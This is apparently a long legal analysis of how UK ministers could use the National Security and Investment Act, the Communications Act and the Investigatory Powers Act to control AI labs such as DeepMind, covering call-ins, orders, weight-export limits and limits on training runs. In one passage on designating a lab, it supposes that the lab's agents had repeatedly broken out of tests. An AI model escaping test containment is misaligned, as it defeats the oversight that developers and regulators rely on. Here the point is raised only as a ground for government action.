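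Ministers cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action and called in the other 4.4%, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* (2026), by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that the call-in rate has barely changed in three years. It also reports that acquirers with American links featured in 23% of call-ins in 2025–26, compared with 30% for China and 52% for the UK. (A deal can count under more than one country.) So an American buyer can't assume that Britain's alliance with the US will spare it an assessment.

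### What counts as an AI company?

Artificial intelligence is one of the 17 areas. Schedule 3 to the regulations defines it as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing that approximates human-like abilities such as reasoning or planning, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective.

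Frontier models fit that description, but the schedule also has a purpose test. A company is covered only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use AI, for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The definition works well enough for AI with a particular job. Wayve's driving software has to identify objects on the road, so an investor who bought 30% of Wayve would almost certainly have to notify. ElevenLabs' synthetic voices may fall outside the definition altogether. The definition is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers may have no particular purpose in mind. DeepMind is a fairly easy case because it publishes research on both robotics and cyber security. A young company doing basic research on general learning methods could have real doubt about whether its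 investors must notify.

The government plans to change the definition. In July 2025 it proposed leaving out companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally, and adding the development of AI systems where this creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or results in technology not available to consumers. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reported that the government expected the AI changes to take 1 to 50 businesses out of scope and reduce notifications by 1 to 10 a year.

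The government narrowed the plan further in its response to the consultation on the regulations, published on 12 March 2026. The AI schedule would now focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, and exclude most of those that only use them. It would also exclude the use of AI systems licensed from someone else, and some routine modification and testing. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not adopt one in its response.

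The March document did not change the law, because the new definition needs secondary legislation. Darren Jones, the minister then responsible, wrote that he intended to put it to Parliament later in 2026. In October, the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the government's main web page on the regime, still listed the consultation response as the latest step, so the 2021 definition appears to still be in force. The planned definition would fit frontier labs better, since they plainly create AI systems, whatever those systems are for.

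In the same response, the government confirmed that it will add data centres run for other companies to the list of sensitive activities, and it rejected a minimum size. Anyone buying more than 25% of a British company that rents out AI computing space would then have to notify the government, even if the company did no AI research.

None of this limits the call-in power. Ministers can call in a deal outside the 17 areas, although they are less likely to.

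### How far back can ministers go?

The Act came into force on 4 January 2022, but it covers deals from 12 November 2020 onwards, the day after the government introduced the bill. The earlier date was meant to stop companies rushing deals through while Parliament debated the bill. The deadline for calling in a completed deal depends on when it happened and when ministers found out.

| When the trigger event took place | Deadline for a call-in |
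|---|---|
| Before 12 November 2020 | Ministers cannot call it in |
| 12 November 2020 to 3 January 2022, and ministers knew of it by then | 3 July 2022 |
| 12 November 2020 to 3 January 2022, and ministers found out later | Six months after they found out, and no later than 3 January 2027 |
| From 4 January 2022 | Six months after ministers found out, and no later than five years after the event |
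| From 4 January 2022, if the buyer had to get approval and did not | Six months after ministers found out, with no five-year limit |

The six-month limit will usually matter more than the five-year one, at least for deals that make the news. Section 2 does not specify what makes a minister "become aware" of a trigger event, so a company could argue that a prominent news report was enough.

When ministers call in an old deal, they judge the risk on the day they decide, not the risk when the deal took place. A sale of AI technology that looked harmless in 2023 could look risky in 2026, though the risk still has to come from the sale.

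### DeepMind

Ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it took place before November 2020. DeepMind's growth since then does not allow them to intervene either. Google has not gained control of the company by making it more capable, and it already owns all of it, so its shareholding cannot cross another percentage threshold.

It is less clear whether ministers can call in DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, which was a team within Google, not a separate company. If the merger only changed who managed whom, nobody acquired a right or interest in anything, so there was no trigger event. But Google may have rewritten the contracts between its companies at the same time. If the new terms gave Google LLC wider rights over DeepMind's code or research, Google LLC would have gained control over assets. That would be a trigger event, and the five-year limit would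 not run out until 2028. Google would say that ministers had known about the merger since it was announced in April 2023, so their six months ended that October. Ministers could reply that they did not know about the new contracts. They would have the better argument, because the six months run from when they learn of the trigger event.

Ministers can demand to see those contracts. Section 19 lets them issue a notice requiring information from any company incorporated or doing business in Britain, which includes both DeepMind Technologies and Google LLC. AISI has no similar power, but ministers could not use theirs to collect safety test results generally, because each demand must be proportionate and relate to their functions under the Act.

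The Act also has no exemption for deals within a corporate group. As the law firm Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* (2026) explains, internal reorganisations are covered even when the ultimate owner stays the same. If Alphabet moved the shares in DeepMind Technologies from DeepMind Holdings to another subsidiary, that subsidiary would go from owning none of the company to owning all of it. It would need approval first, assuming DeepMind Technologies itself carries on AI work in Britain of the listed kind. (Other Alphabet companies employ the staff, which complicates the point.)

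The government said in July 2025 that it would end mandatory notification for certain internal reorganisations, according to Ashurst's *Proposed updates to the UK National Security and Investment Act Regulations*. The March 2026 response did not mention the plan, and Cripps found no timetable for it. After the change, ministers could presumably still call in a reorganisation that worried them.

### Moving DeepMind's weights to America

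Suppose DeepMind Technologies owned the weights of a new model and assigned them to Google LLC. Google LLC would gain a new legal right. Google could argue that its control had not increased, because it could already tell its subsidiary what to do with the weights. Ministers would answer that an owner can sell, alter or delete the weights itself, without acting through the directors of a British company, and that Parliament did not exempt transfers within a group. The question is close, and no reported case appears to settle it.

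The British company may never own the weights. If its research contracts make Google LLC the owner of each result from the moment it exists, the British company has nothing to assign. Copying the weights from a computer in London to one in Ohio would also give Google no new right, though export controls might apply. But if the contracts make the British company the first owner and have it assign the results later, each assignment could be a trigger event. DeepMind Technologies' main business is contract research for other Alphabet companies, so there might be many such assignments for ministers to call in.

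Ministers would still need to identify a risk that came from the handover. The policy statement lists the erosion of Britain's technological capabilities among the harms that concern them. Under the statement, they also consider what foreign governments can require of a buyer. They could argue that once an American company owned the weights, British access would depend on the American government, which cut off Anthropic's British customers in June 2026. This argument is reasonable if the British company really had independent control beforehand, but much weaker if Google, which was always subject to American law, already made the decisions.

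A minister would find it harder to justify calling in the deal if the real concern was that the model could help people build weapons, because the model would be equally useful for that whichever Alphabet company owned it.

### Labs founded or funded since 2020

Newer companies are more exposed to the Act because they are still selling shares. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company, in 2021. Under the policy statement, creating a company counts only if control of an existing company or asset also changes hands. The most likely asset here is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system. If DeepMind gave Isomorphic rights to AlphaFold code or know-how that year, the Act applies to the transfer retroactively. If ministers did not know of the transfer by 4 January 2022, then as of 6 December 2026 they have four weeks left to call it in, subject to the six-month limit. It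 is hard to see what risk they would cite, since both companies are in London and have the same parent.

In March 2025, Isomorphic raised $600 million in a round led by Thrive Capital, an American investment firm. Whether that was a trigger event depends on how many shares and votes each investor received, and on whether any gained material influence. The duty to notify is also doubtful, because designing drugs is not obviously one of the purposes in the AI schedule. The schedule on synthetic biology might apply, though.

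The Act seems best suited to companies like Ineffable Intelligence, a British company with its own research and outside investors. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), left to found it in London. Founding the company did not in itself trigger the Act, but each large investment since then could have, and so could any future takeover.

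Venture capital investors often take less than 25% of a company and ask for a board seat and some vetoes. Such a deal would usually not need to be notified, but ministers could call it in if it gave the investor material influence. If a foreign technology company later tried to buy the whole lab, ministers could intervene before the sale went through. The lab's weights, code and staff might all still be in Britain then, and the sale itself would create the risk of losing them. Ministers have no comparable opportunity with DeepMind, because Google bought it too early for the call-in power to apply.

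### London offices, hiring and licences

A foreign lab that opens a London office does not gain control of a British AI company. Signing the lease gives it an interest in land, which is technically a trigger event, but any risk would have to come from its control of the building. That might be a concern next to a military site, but not in an ordinary office block in King's Cross.

The office can affect later deals, though. Once a lab does AI research of the listed kind in Britain, an investor may need British approval before buying more than 25% of it, even if both are American.

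Hiring is harder for ministers to call in. A lab that recruits a rival's researchers gains their skills, but people are not assets under the NSI Act, and an employment contract mostly gives the employer a claim on future work. In several recent American deals, however, a large company hired a start-up's leaders and also paid for a licence to its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, and the British competition regulator reviewed the deal as a merger. The licence would be easier to call in than the hiring, because it gives the buyer a new right to use code or models. Ministers could take the hiring into account when assessing how much the buyer would gain from the licence.

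The policy statement gives a similar example, in which a university licenses AI research to a logistics company for use in warehouse robots. A foreign investment firm owns a minority of the logistics company, and the law in that firm's home country lets the government access private companies' data. Ministers might call in the licence. They do look at intellectual property deals. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office published a decision on *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property*, which concerned chipmaking technology that Lace Lithography was acquiring from the University of Birmingham.

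### Why a training run is not a trigger event

Ministers cannot call in a training run, however dangerous they expect the model to be, because the lab is making something new and nobody is taking over an existing company or asset.

A minister might argue that a lab gains control of an asset during a training run, because it acquires rights in the weights as the run produces them, but a court would probably conclude that the minister was trying to turn an investment law into a licensing system for AI. The wording of section 9 might just about cover this, and ministers could then intervene during the run, because they can call in arrangements that are still in progress. But the Act is about acquisitions, and its rules on voluntary notices describe a seller as someone who gives up control, whereas a training run has no seller. The policy statement's approach to new companies also counts against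 the argument, since it requires control of something that already exists to change hands.

Ministers could call in some of the deals that a lab makes for a training run. If a lab rents a data centre in Britain or buys chips for one, it gains control of property that is already in the UK, so no further link to the country is needed. Ministers are mainly interested in land near sensitive sites, but under the policy statement they may also consider what the buyer intends to do with the land. They could call in the lease of a large data centre because they believed the lab would use it to train a dangerous model. The risk would arguably come from the lease, since the lab could not carry out the run there without it.

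That argument is untested, and it would only work against a lab that needed new British computing capacity. Chips and buildings abroad qualify only if the lab uses them in connection with activities or customers in Britain. A new American data centre might qualify because of work by DeepMind's London researchers. If Google did a training run in a data centre it already controlled, ministers would have no new acquisition to call in.

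## What can a national security order require of a lab?

Once ministers have validly called in a deal, they can order the companies involved to do, or not do, almost anything that would reduce a national security risk the deal creates. Louise Haigh, who became Minister for the Cabinet Office in July 2026, now makes these decisions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

### How long the process takes

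Officials first check that a company's notice is complete. In 2025–26 this took an average of 11 working days for mandatory notices and 13 for voluntary ones, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The time limits in the National Security and Investment Act 2021 then apply:

| Stage | Time limit | What ministers need in order to start it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 30 working days | A complete notice |
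| Initial assessment | 30 working days | A reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk |
| Additional period | 45 working days | A reasonable belief that the deal creates a risk, and a need for more time |
| Voluntary period | Whatever the buyer agrees to | Proof that the risk probably exists, and a need for time to consider an order |

If time runs out and the buyer won't agree to a voluntary period of extra time, ministers must either make a final order or let the deal go ahead unconditionally. In 2025–26, they used the additional period 18 times and a voluntary period three times, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

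The assessment clock stops when ministers demand information or summon a witness, and restarts once they are satisfied with the response or the deadline for it has passed. In 2025–26, the median final order came 69 working days after the call-in by the statutory clock, but 97 with the pauses included, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The median from the day the notice arrived was 122 working days, or nearly six months, in which time a lab could start and finish a training run.

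But ministers can move faster than that. They can call in a deal that nobody has notified, and the Act sets no minimum length for an assessment. They can make a final order as soon as they have enough evidence and have considered what the companies say.

### Interim orders

Ministers can make an interim order at any time during the assessment to deal with "pre-emptive action", which means anything that might prejudice their handling of the call-in. The order must be necessary and proportionate for preventing or reversing that action, or reducing its effects. It can take effect on the day of the call-in, and the Act does not require ministers to consider the companies' arguments first, although it does for a final order.

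A buyer cannot lawfully complete a deal that needs approval while ministers are still assessing it. For other deals, the call-in alone does not stop the companies from carrying on, so an AI lab could transfer its model to the buyer before ministers decide. The weights of a trillion-parameter model might take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. A later order could require the buyer to delete them, but officials would struggle to confirm that no copies remained. An interim order could require the lab to keep the weights where they are, block the buyer's staff from its systems and preserve the access logs.

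Ministers might even be able to use an interim order to pause a training run. If the buyer started training its own model on the lab's private data, the new weights would combine the two companies' work, and nobody could cleanly separate it if ministers later blocked the deal. Ministers could reasonably call that pre-emptive action. They would have a much weaker case against a run that the lab had planned before the deal and was carrying out alone, since it would not make the deal harder to undo. Any interim order would end when ministers made a final order or cleared the deal.

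### The test for a final order

Section 26 requires ministers to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a trigger event and that a national security risk has arisen or would arise from it. They have to show only that the risk probably exists, not that harm is likely. They must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate for preventing, remedying or mitigating "the risk", meaning the risk from the deal, not every danger the company might pose.

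The Act puts few other limits on what an order can contain. An order can require a person, or a category of people, "to do, or not to do, particular things". It can appoint someone to run or supervise activities, and it can forbid the companies to reveal its terms. According to White & Case, past orders have included security rules for staff, buildings and information, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions. The law firm Katten (2026) also lists restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data, and these would suit model weights well.

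A final order lasts until ministers revoke it, unless it includes an end date. Ministers must keep it under review and can vary it. When they are unsure about a lab, this gives them a reason to impose a few conditions rather than clear the deal. Clearing it normally ends their power to intervene in it, but they can tighten conditions later, provided the changes still address a risk from the original deal.

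Ministers must publish a notice of each final order with a summary and reasons, but they can leave out anything that would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. The public might therefore learn that a lab was under an order without learning exactly what the order required.

### Manchester, Newport and Upp

In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. SCAMP chips process images on the camera sensor itself. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which then ran the regime, said in *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and that the national security risk would arise when the Chinese company received the intellectual property.

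The licence was enough for ministers to make an order, even though no company changed hands and the university would have kept the technology. Ministers could treat a licence for model weights in the same way. They also controlled what the university did afterwards. According to BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), a January 2023 change to the order clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and let it share the technology in certain circumstances if ministers agreed.

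In the Newport case, the buyer already owned the factory when ministers intervened. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales, from 14% to 100%. Ministers called in the deal in May 2022 and in November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company. This was the first time they had used the Act to undo a completed company takeover, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition* (2022). Nexperia (2022) objected that two earlier security reviews had cleared the purchase. It sold the factory to Vishay, an American chipmaker, in 2024.

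The reasons are especially relevant to AI because they concerned future risks. In *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022), BEIS said that the site might return to making compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials other than plain silicon, and that this could undermine British capabilities. The location could also give Nexperia access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of chip companies. Ministers can therefore act on what a buyer could do with a lab's technology and staff, before any misuse has happened.

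LetterOne, a Luxembourg investment group, tested how far the courts would support ministers. It bought a British broadband company in January 2021 and renamed it Upp. In December 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp. They were concerned about the Russian nationals among LetterOne's ultimate owners, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2025). LetterOne had offered to keep Upp's assets in Britain and accept monitoring and audits, according to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court Upholds Government Order to Divest in First Judgment* (2024), but ministers insisted on a sale.

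LetterOne lost its challenge in the High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024). It had sold Upp to a rival at a loss, as ISPreview's *Court Rejects L1 Compensation Appeal Over Forced Sale of UK Broadband Network* (2025) reports. The Act lets ministers give financial help after a final order, but they refused LetterOne's request for it, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation*. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that LetterOne had no right to full market value for Upp. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* says the judgment confirmed that ministers have wide discretion.

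LetterOne has since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the state can take property in the public interest without ensuring that the owner recovers its market value, according to the court's summary of *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026). The answer matters to investors in AI labs. A forced sale could do more damage to a lab than to a broadband company, because researchers can leave and models can become outdated while the owner looks for a buyer.

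### How often ministers intervene

Few deals end in a final order. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, according to Clifford Chance. Eight allowed the deal with conditions and one blocked it. In four other cases the companies withdrew after a call-in, so counting only final orders slightly understates the regime's effect.

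AI featured in 7% of the call-ins (about four deals), down from 21% the year before, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). None of the nine final orders was associated with AI, though three were associated with data infrastructure, which includes some data centres serving public bodies.

*It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that American buyers were involved in 28% of the notifications that officials accepted and two of the nine final orders. Chinese buyers were involved in only 2% of accepted notifications but three of the final orders. An American company buying a British lab should therefore expect much less suspicion than a Chinese one.

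No frontier lab is publicly known to be under a final order. The nearest examples involve chips. One is the Manchester licence. In another, ministers blocked a Hong Kong company's purchase of Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip design software, in August 2022.

### Reach abroad and penalties

Interim and final orders can control what a person does outside Britain if that person is a British national, normally lives in Britain, is a company or other body formed under British law, or carries on business in Britain. A London lab would have to obey an order even when using a rented data centre in Ohio, and so would a foreign buyer that does business in Britain.

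A foreign investment fund with no British business would be harder to control. If it bought a British lab, ministers could demand information from it abroad, because the Act makes special provision for buyers, but the Act has no matching provision for orders. Ministers could control what the fund did inside Britain and order the lab not to send it anything, but they could not tell the fund what to do in its own country. They would therefore need to stop the weights from leaving Britain.

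Breaking an interim or final order without a reasonable excuse is a crime wherever it happens, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Directors and managers can be guilty alongside the company if they consented to the breach, deliberately ignored it or were negligent. Only the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring a case in England and Wales.

Ministers can instead impose a fine if they are satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed the offence. The maximum for a business is £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can add a daily fine of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, whichever is higher, until the company complies. An appeal normally delays payment.

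Turnover includes businesses that the offender owns or controls, but the Act does not mention the offender's parent, so it matters which company the order names. On its 2024 turnover, DeepMind Technologies' maximum fixed fine would be about £66 million. Alphabet's revenue that year was about $350 billion, so its maximum for the same breach would be about $17.5 billion.

The financial penalty for ignoring a demand for information is much smaller, at most £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, or about £5.5 million for a full year. A large lab could easily afford that, although individuals could face up to two years in prison.

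Ministers can also ask a court for an injunction, even if the person is outside Britain. The government has been lenient so far, at least about missed notifications. In 2025–26 it found 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval, but fined nobody and accepted assurances that this would not happen again.

### A possible order for a London lab

Suppose a foreign technology company wants to buy all of a London lab that owns its models and employs 150 researchers. Ministers call in the deal and decide that the main risk is losing control of the models to a company that a foreign government can command. They allow the purchase on these terms:

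1. The order binds the buyer, the lab and all their subsidiaries and affiliates.
2. The lab keeps a complete copy of the weights of its listed models in Britain. Nobody may send a copy abroad without the minister's written consent.
3. Only named people who have passed security checks may access the weights directly. The buyer's other staff may use the models but not download them.
4. A government observer may attend the lab's board and safety meetings, read their papers and inspect the access logs.
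5. The lab gives 60 days' notice before licensing a listed model or moving a research team abroad.
6. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the minister reviews the order after three years.

Ministers have already used some similar terms. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025), an order about a British company's planned joint venture with a Chinese one, covers subsidiaries, controlled entities and affiliates as well as the main parties. In an order about a lab, the same coverage would stop the buyer from avoiding the restrictions by giving the weights to a sister company.

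The observer would give officials a legal right to see inside a lab, which AISI does not have. AISI staff could do the job, since section 26 lets ministers appoint a person to supervise activities. But the observer's role would have to relate to the risk from the purchase, so an order about foreign control would not entitle officials to inspect everything the lab did.

Keeping the weights in Britain would be difficult, because a lab that wants to build a frontier model will probably have to rent computers abroad, and the training run will create the new weights there. If the order covered future models, a strict ban on holding weights abroad would in effect ban the lab from most large training runs. Ministers could instead approve particular foreign data centres and require the lab to delete the weights there after the run.

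The buyer could also learn a lot without the weights. It could ask the lab's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, or it could transfer the researchers to its headquarters. The order could limit both, but with enough restrictions the buyer would be paying for a company it could hardly use, and blocking the deal might be simpler.

### Could the order limit the size of training runs?

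Suppose ministers add a seventh term that bars the lab from any training run of more than 10^26 operations without their consent. That threshold is ten times the 10^25 operations that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about a month on 100,000 chips, but about 18 months on Isambard-AI in Bristol. So the lab would probably need a foreign data centre to exceed the limit. The order could still apply there because the lab is a British company.

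No court has ruled on a limit like this. The wording of section 26 helps ministers, since starting a training run is clearly a "particular thing" that an order can forbid. It is harder to say whether the risk comes from the purchase.

Ministers would have a good argument if the lab could not afford such a run alone and the buyer would supply the money and chips. The purchase would then make the larger model possible and put it under foreign control. The Newport order supports this argument, because it was also based on what a site might do under its new owner. Ministers could add that a limit is milder than blocking the deal, which they might also be entitled to do, and that courts give them wide discretion over national security.

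The lab would have a good objection to the limit if it had already arranged the money and chips for the run, because the limit would then not address a risk from the deal. It could also argue that ministers were using an investment law to license AI development, as it could if they called in the run itself.

Each term of an order has to be necessary and proportionate for dealing with the risk from the deal, so it is not enough that a limit on computing operations is milder than a complete block. If ministers were worried about a foreign government getting the model, security rules and a ban on exporting the weights would deal with that more directly. The number of operations is also a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.

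The lab would probably win a challenge to a permanent limit on all its training. Ministers would have a better chance of defending a limit that applied only to runs that relied on the buyer's money or computers, and only until the lab had met specified security conditions. They would need evidence that the lab could not have done those runs without the deal. They could use information notices to get this evidence, including the lab's accounts, its existing computing contracts and the buyer's plans for it.

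If even a valid limit applied only to the lab, the buyer could avoid it by hiring the lab's researchers and doing the run itself. Ministers could extend the limit to the buyer's use of the lab's code, data and know-how, since the buyer would get those through the purchase. They would find it much harder to justify limiting models the buyer was already developing independently.

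## Could telecommunications law cut off a lab?

Ministers can use telecommunications law without waiting for a deal. But Parliament wrote its powers for companies that run networks or carry other people's messages, and an AI lab may do neither. Four of them could plausibly affect a lab:

| Power | Who receives the order | Test | What the order can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated vendor direction | A public communications provider | Necessary for national security, and proportionate | Stop using, restrict or remove a named supplier's products |
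| Section 132 direction | Anyone providing an electronic communications network or service, or associated facilities | Reasonable grounds to think it necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Suspend or restrict the network, service or facility |
| National security notice | A telecommunications operator in the UK | Necessary for national security, proportionate, and approved by a judicial commissioner | Take the steps that ministers specify |
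| Technical capability notice | A telecommunications operator, in the UK or abroad | Necessary so that the operator can assist with warrants, proportionate, and approved by a judicial commissioner | Keep the ability to hand over communications or data |

Judicial commissioners are serving or retired senior judges who help to oversee surveillance.

### How ministers removed Huawei

Designated vendor directions let ministers control which suppliers phone and broadband companies use. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added this power to the Communications Act 2003. Ministers issue a notice designating a supplier and direct one or more public communications providers to limit their use of its products. These providers are companies that run networks or services for the public, or facilities that support those networks or services.

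Ministers must consult the supplier and the providers where practicable, give reasons, and lay copies of the documents before Parliament. They can skip any step they think would be contrary to national security.

The best-known target is Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In July 2020, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from some chip technology, ministers announced that British carriers would have to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers did not yet have the legal power to require this. Parliament passed the Act in November 2021, ministers consulted Huawei and the carriers in early 2022, and that October they issued the notice and sent the direction to 35 companies.

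Ministers banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks with immediate effect, but gave carriers time to remove what they already had. The deadline for removing it from the core, the part of a network that routes traffic and controls access, was the end of 2023. Ministers had first proposed January 2023 and moved the date after the consultation. BT still missed the later deadline for some of its older mobile services, and there is no public sign that ministers fined it.

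A direction against an AI supplier could work much faster. The Act requires ministers to allow a reasonable time to comply only when they order a carrier to do something, such as remove equipment, so a ban can start at once. It is also usually easier to stop using a software service than to replace equipment on thousands of masts.

A carrier that disobeys a direction risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover from the relevant business, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. Ministers can tell Ofcom to monitor compliance, and Ofcom can make the carrier survey its own network. The direction does not bind the supplier, so the supplier faces no penalty for continuing to make and sell its products.

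### Could ministers designate a lab?

Ministers could probably designate an AI lab, because the Communications Act 2003 lets them designate any person if they consider it necessary in the interests of national security. They can take into account the security of the supplier's products, its ownership and location, and how easily someone could make it act against national security. If a lab's agents had repeatedly broken out of tests, or if a foreign government could order the lab to cut off British users, ministers could give that as a reason.

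But the direction would do the lab little harm. Carriers use AI for customer service, programming and network management, and Vodafone signed a ten-year deal with Google in 2024 that included Gemini models. Ministers could tell Vodafone to stop using Gemini to manage its British network. They would have a weaker case for restricting uses that have little to do with providing the network, such as drafting advertisements. The lab would lose some business and some of its reputation, but it could still sell to everyone else and train new models.

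Ministers also could not use a vendor direction to stop the public using a lab's chatbot. The direction covers what a carrier itself uses to provide its network or service, and a carrier does not use ChatGPT when one of its customers visits the website. Blocking a website or app falls under the Online Safety Act.

### Suspending a network

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets ministers require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's entitlement to run its network or service, altogether or in part. Ofcom decides what terms are needed to carry out the instruction. The suspension lasts indefinitely unless its terms set an end date. Ofcom doesn't have to hear the provider's objections until afterwards, so ministers could probably act within a day.

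The section appears under the heading *Powers to deal with emergencies*, but its text does not require an emergency. Courts can use a heading to help interpret a section, so a lab could argue that ministers should use this power only against sudden dangers. The argument would be stronger if ministers had worried about the lab's model for months before acting.

Anyone who keeps running a suspended network commits a crime. They can be fined, with no fixed upper limit in the Crown Court, but not imprisoned. Ofcom can also require the provider to compensate customers who lose their service.

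### Is a lab or a data centre a communications provider?

A lab does not become a communications provider just by offering a chatbot over the internet. The 2003 Act's definition of an electronic communications service covers internet access, calls and messages that use phone numbers, and other services whose main feature is conveying signals. People use a chatbot for its answers, and other companies' networks usually carry those answers to them. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2019, when it ruled that Gmail was not a communications service because Google did not mainly convey the signals itself. The court was applying an older European definition, but the British one still depends on conveying signals.

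A lab might, however, provide a network. The Act defines a network as a transmission system for conveying signals, including signals between machines, by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy. Operating a network counts as providing it, even if the network does not serve the public.

Large technology companies often own cables or lease dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that the customer connects to its own equipment. Google, for example, owns the Grace Hopper cable, which links New York to Bude in Cornwall. If ministers told BT and the other carriers to disconnect a lab that had private fibre, its private links would keep working. Ministers could not give the lab a vendor direction unless its network also served the public. But they could use section 132 against the lab itself, because a lab that operates its own fibre is running a network.

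Telecommunications law might also cover a company that rents out data centre space if carriers use the building to connect their networks, because the company could be providing "associated facilities". The Cyber Bill would deal with data centres more directly.

Cutting a data centre's outside links would stop it from answering users' requests but might not stop a training run. Once the training data is on site, the chips mostly communicate with each other, and engineers could supervise from inside the building. Cutting the links would do more damage to a run spread over several data centres, like the one that produced the largest version of the first Gemini, because the sites have to keep exchanging results.

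Ministers might also argue that the cables between the chips are a network. Read literally, the definition covers them, and suspending that network would stop the run. But on the same reading, ministers could switch off the computer network in any office or factory. A court would probably want clearer wording before accepting that Parliament had put such a wide power in a telecoms law. Ministers would have a stronger case for suspending fibre that leaves the site.

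If the run were in America, Ofcom could restrict the private links between DeepMind's London researchers and Google's American data centres, but the run would continue and staff in California could take over.

### Notices under the Investigatory Powers Act

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law, uses a much wider category, the telecommunications operator. This covers anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from it. In 2024 Parliament added some foreign companies whose systems other businesses use to serve people in Britain. A company can provide a telecommunications service by helping people to create, manage or store communications, which include messages between a person and a machine. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore probably operators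 under this Act, even if they are not communications providers under the 2003 Act.

A national security notice requires an operator to take, within a reasonable time, the steps it specifies, which ministers must consider necessary for national security. *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the part of the Act that contains the power, makes whatever the notice requires lawful, even if it would otherwise be unlawful. On its face, the power might let ministers order a lab to pause a training run.

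A lab would have good arguments against that reading. The Act's examples are helping the intelligence agencies and dealing with emergencies. The rest of the Act is about surveillance, so a lab could rely on *Padfield* to argue that ministers were using the power for a purpose Parliament never intended. A judicial commissioner would have to approve the notice and might refuse for the same reason.

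The power's history also helps the lab. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which Parliament repealed through the 2016 Act, let ministers order network providers "to do, or not to do" something specific. These orders could be secret and did not automatically expire, according to Open Rights Group's *Telecommunications Act 1984*, and the intelligence agencies used them to collect phone records in bulk. The current power mentions only taking steps. A lab could argue that Parliament deliberately dropped the power to forbid things, but ministers could answer that shutting down a computer is a step.

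Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can give a national security notice only to an operator "in the United Kingdom". Google LLC offers Gemini to British users but is an American company, so it is debatable whether it is "in" the UK. DeepMind Technologies is clearly in the UK, but it is a contract research company and might count as an operator only because it controls its office networks.

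A technical capability notice can go to a company abroad, but it only makes sure that an operator can help when the authorities have a warrant or another authorisation. If a lab offered encrypted chats that it could not read, ministers might order it to keep a way of reading them. They could not use the notice to get the lab's weights for safety testing or to stop it training a model. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exclude companies that provide a telecommunications service only as part of banking, insurance or similar work, but make no such exception for AI.

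Ministers can ask a court for an injunction to enforce either kind of notice. They can do so against a company abroad if the notice is a capability notice concerning interception or communications data. A recipient cannot reveal a notice without permission, so some labs may already have received one without the public knowing.

### The Apple dispute

The clearest example of a secret British order to an American technology company concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a user's iCloud data. Only the user's devices hold the keys, so Apple cannot read the data even if the police have a warrant.

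In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice requiring access to the data of users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. Apple soon stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off, but it kept the feature everywhere else.

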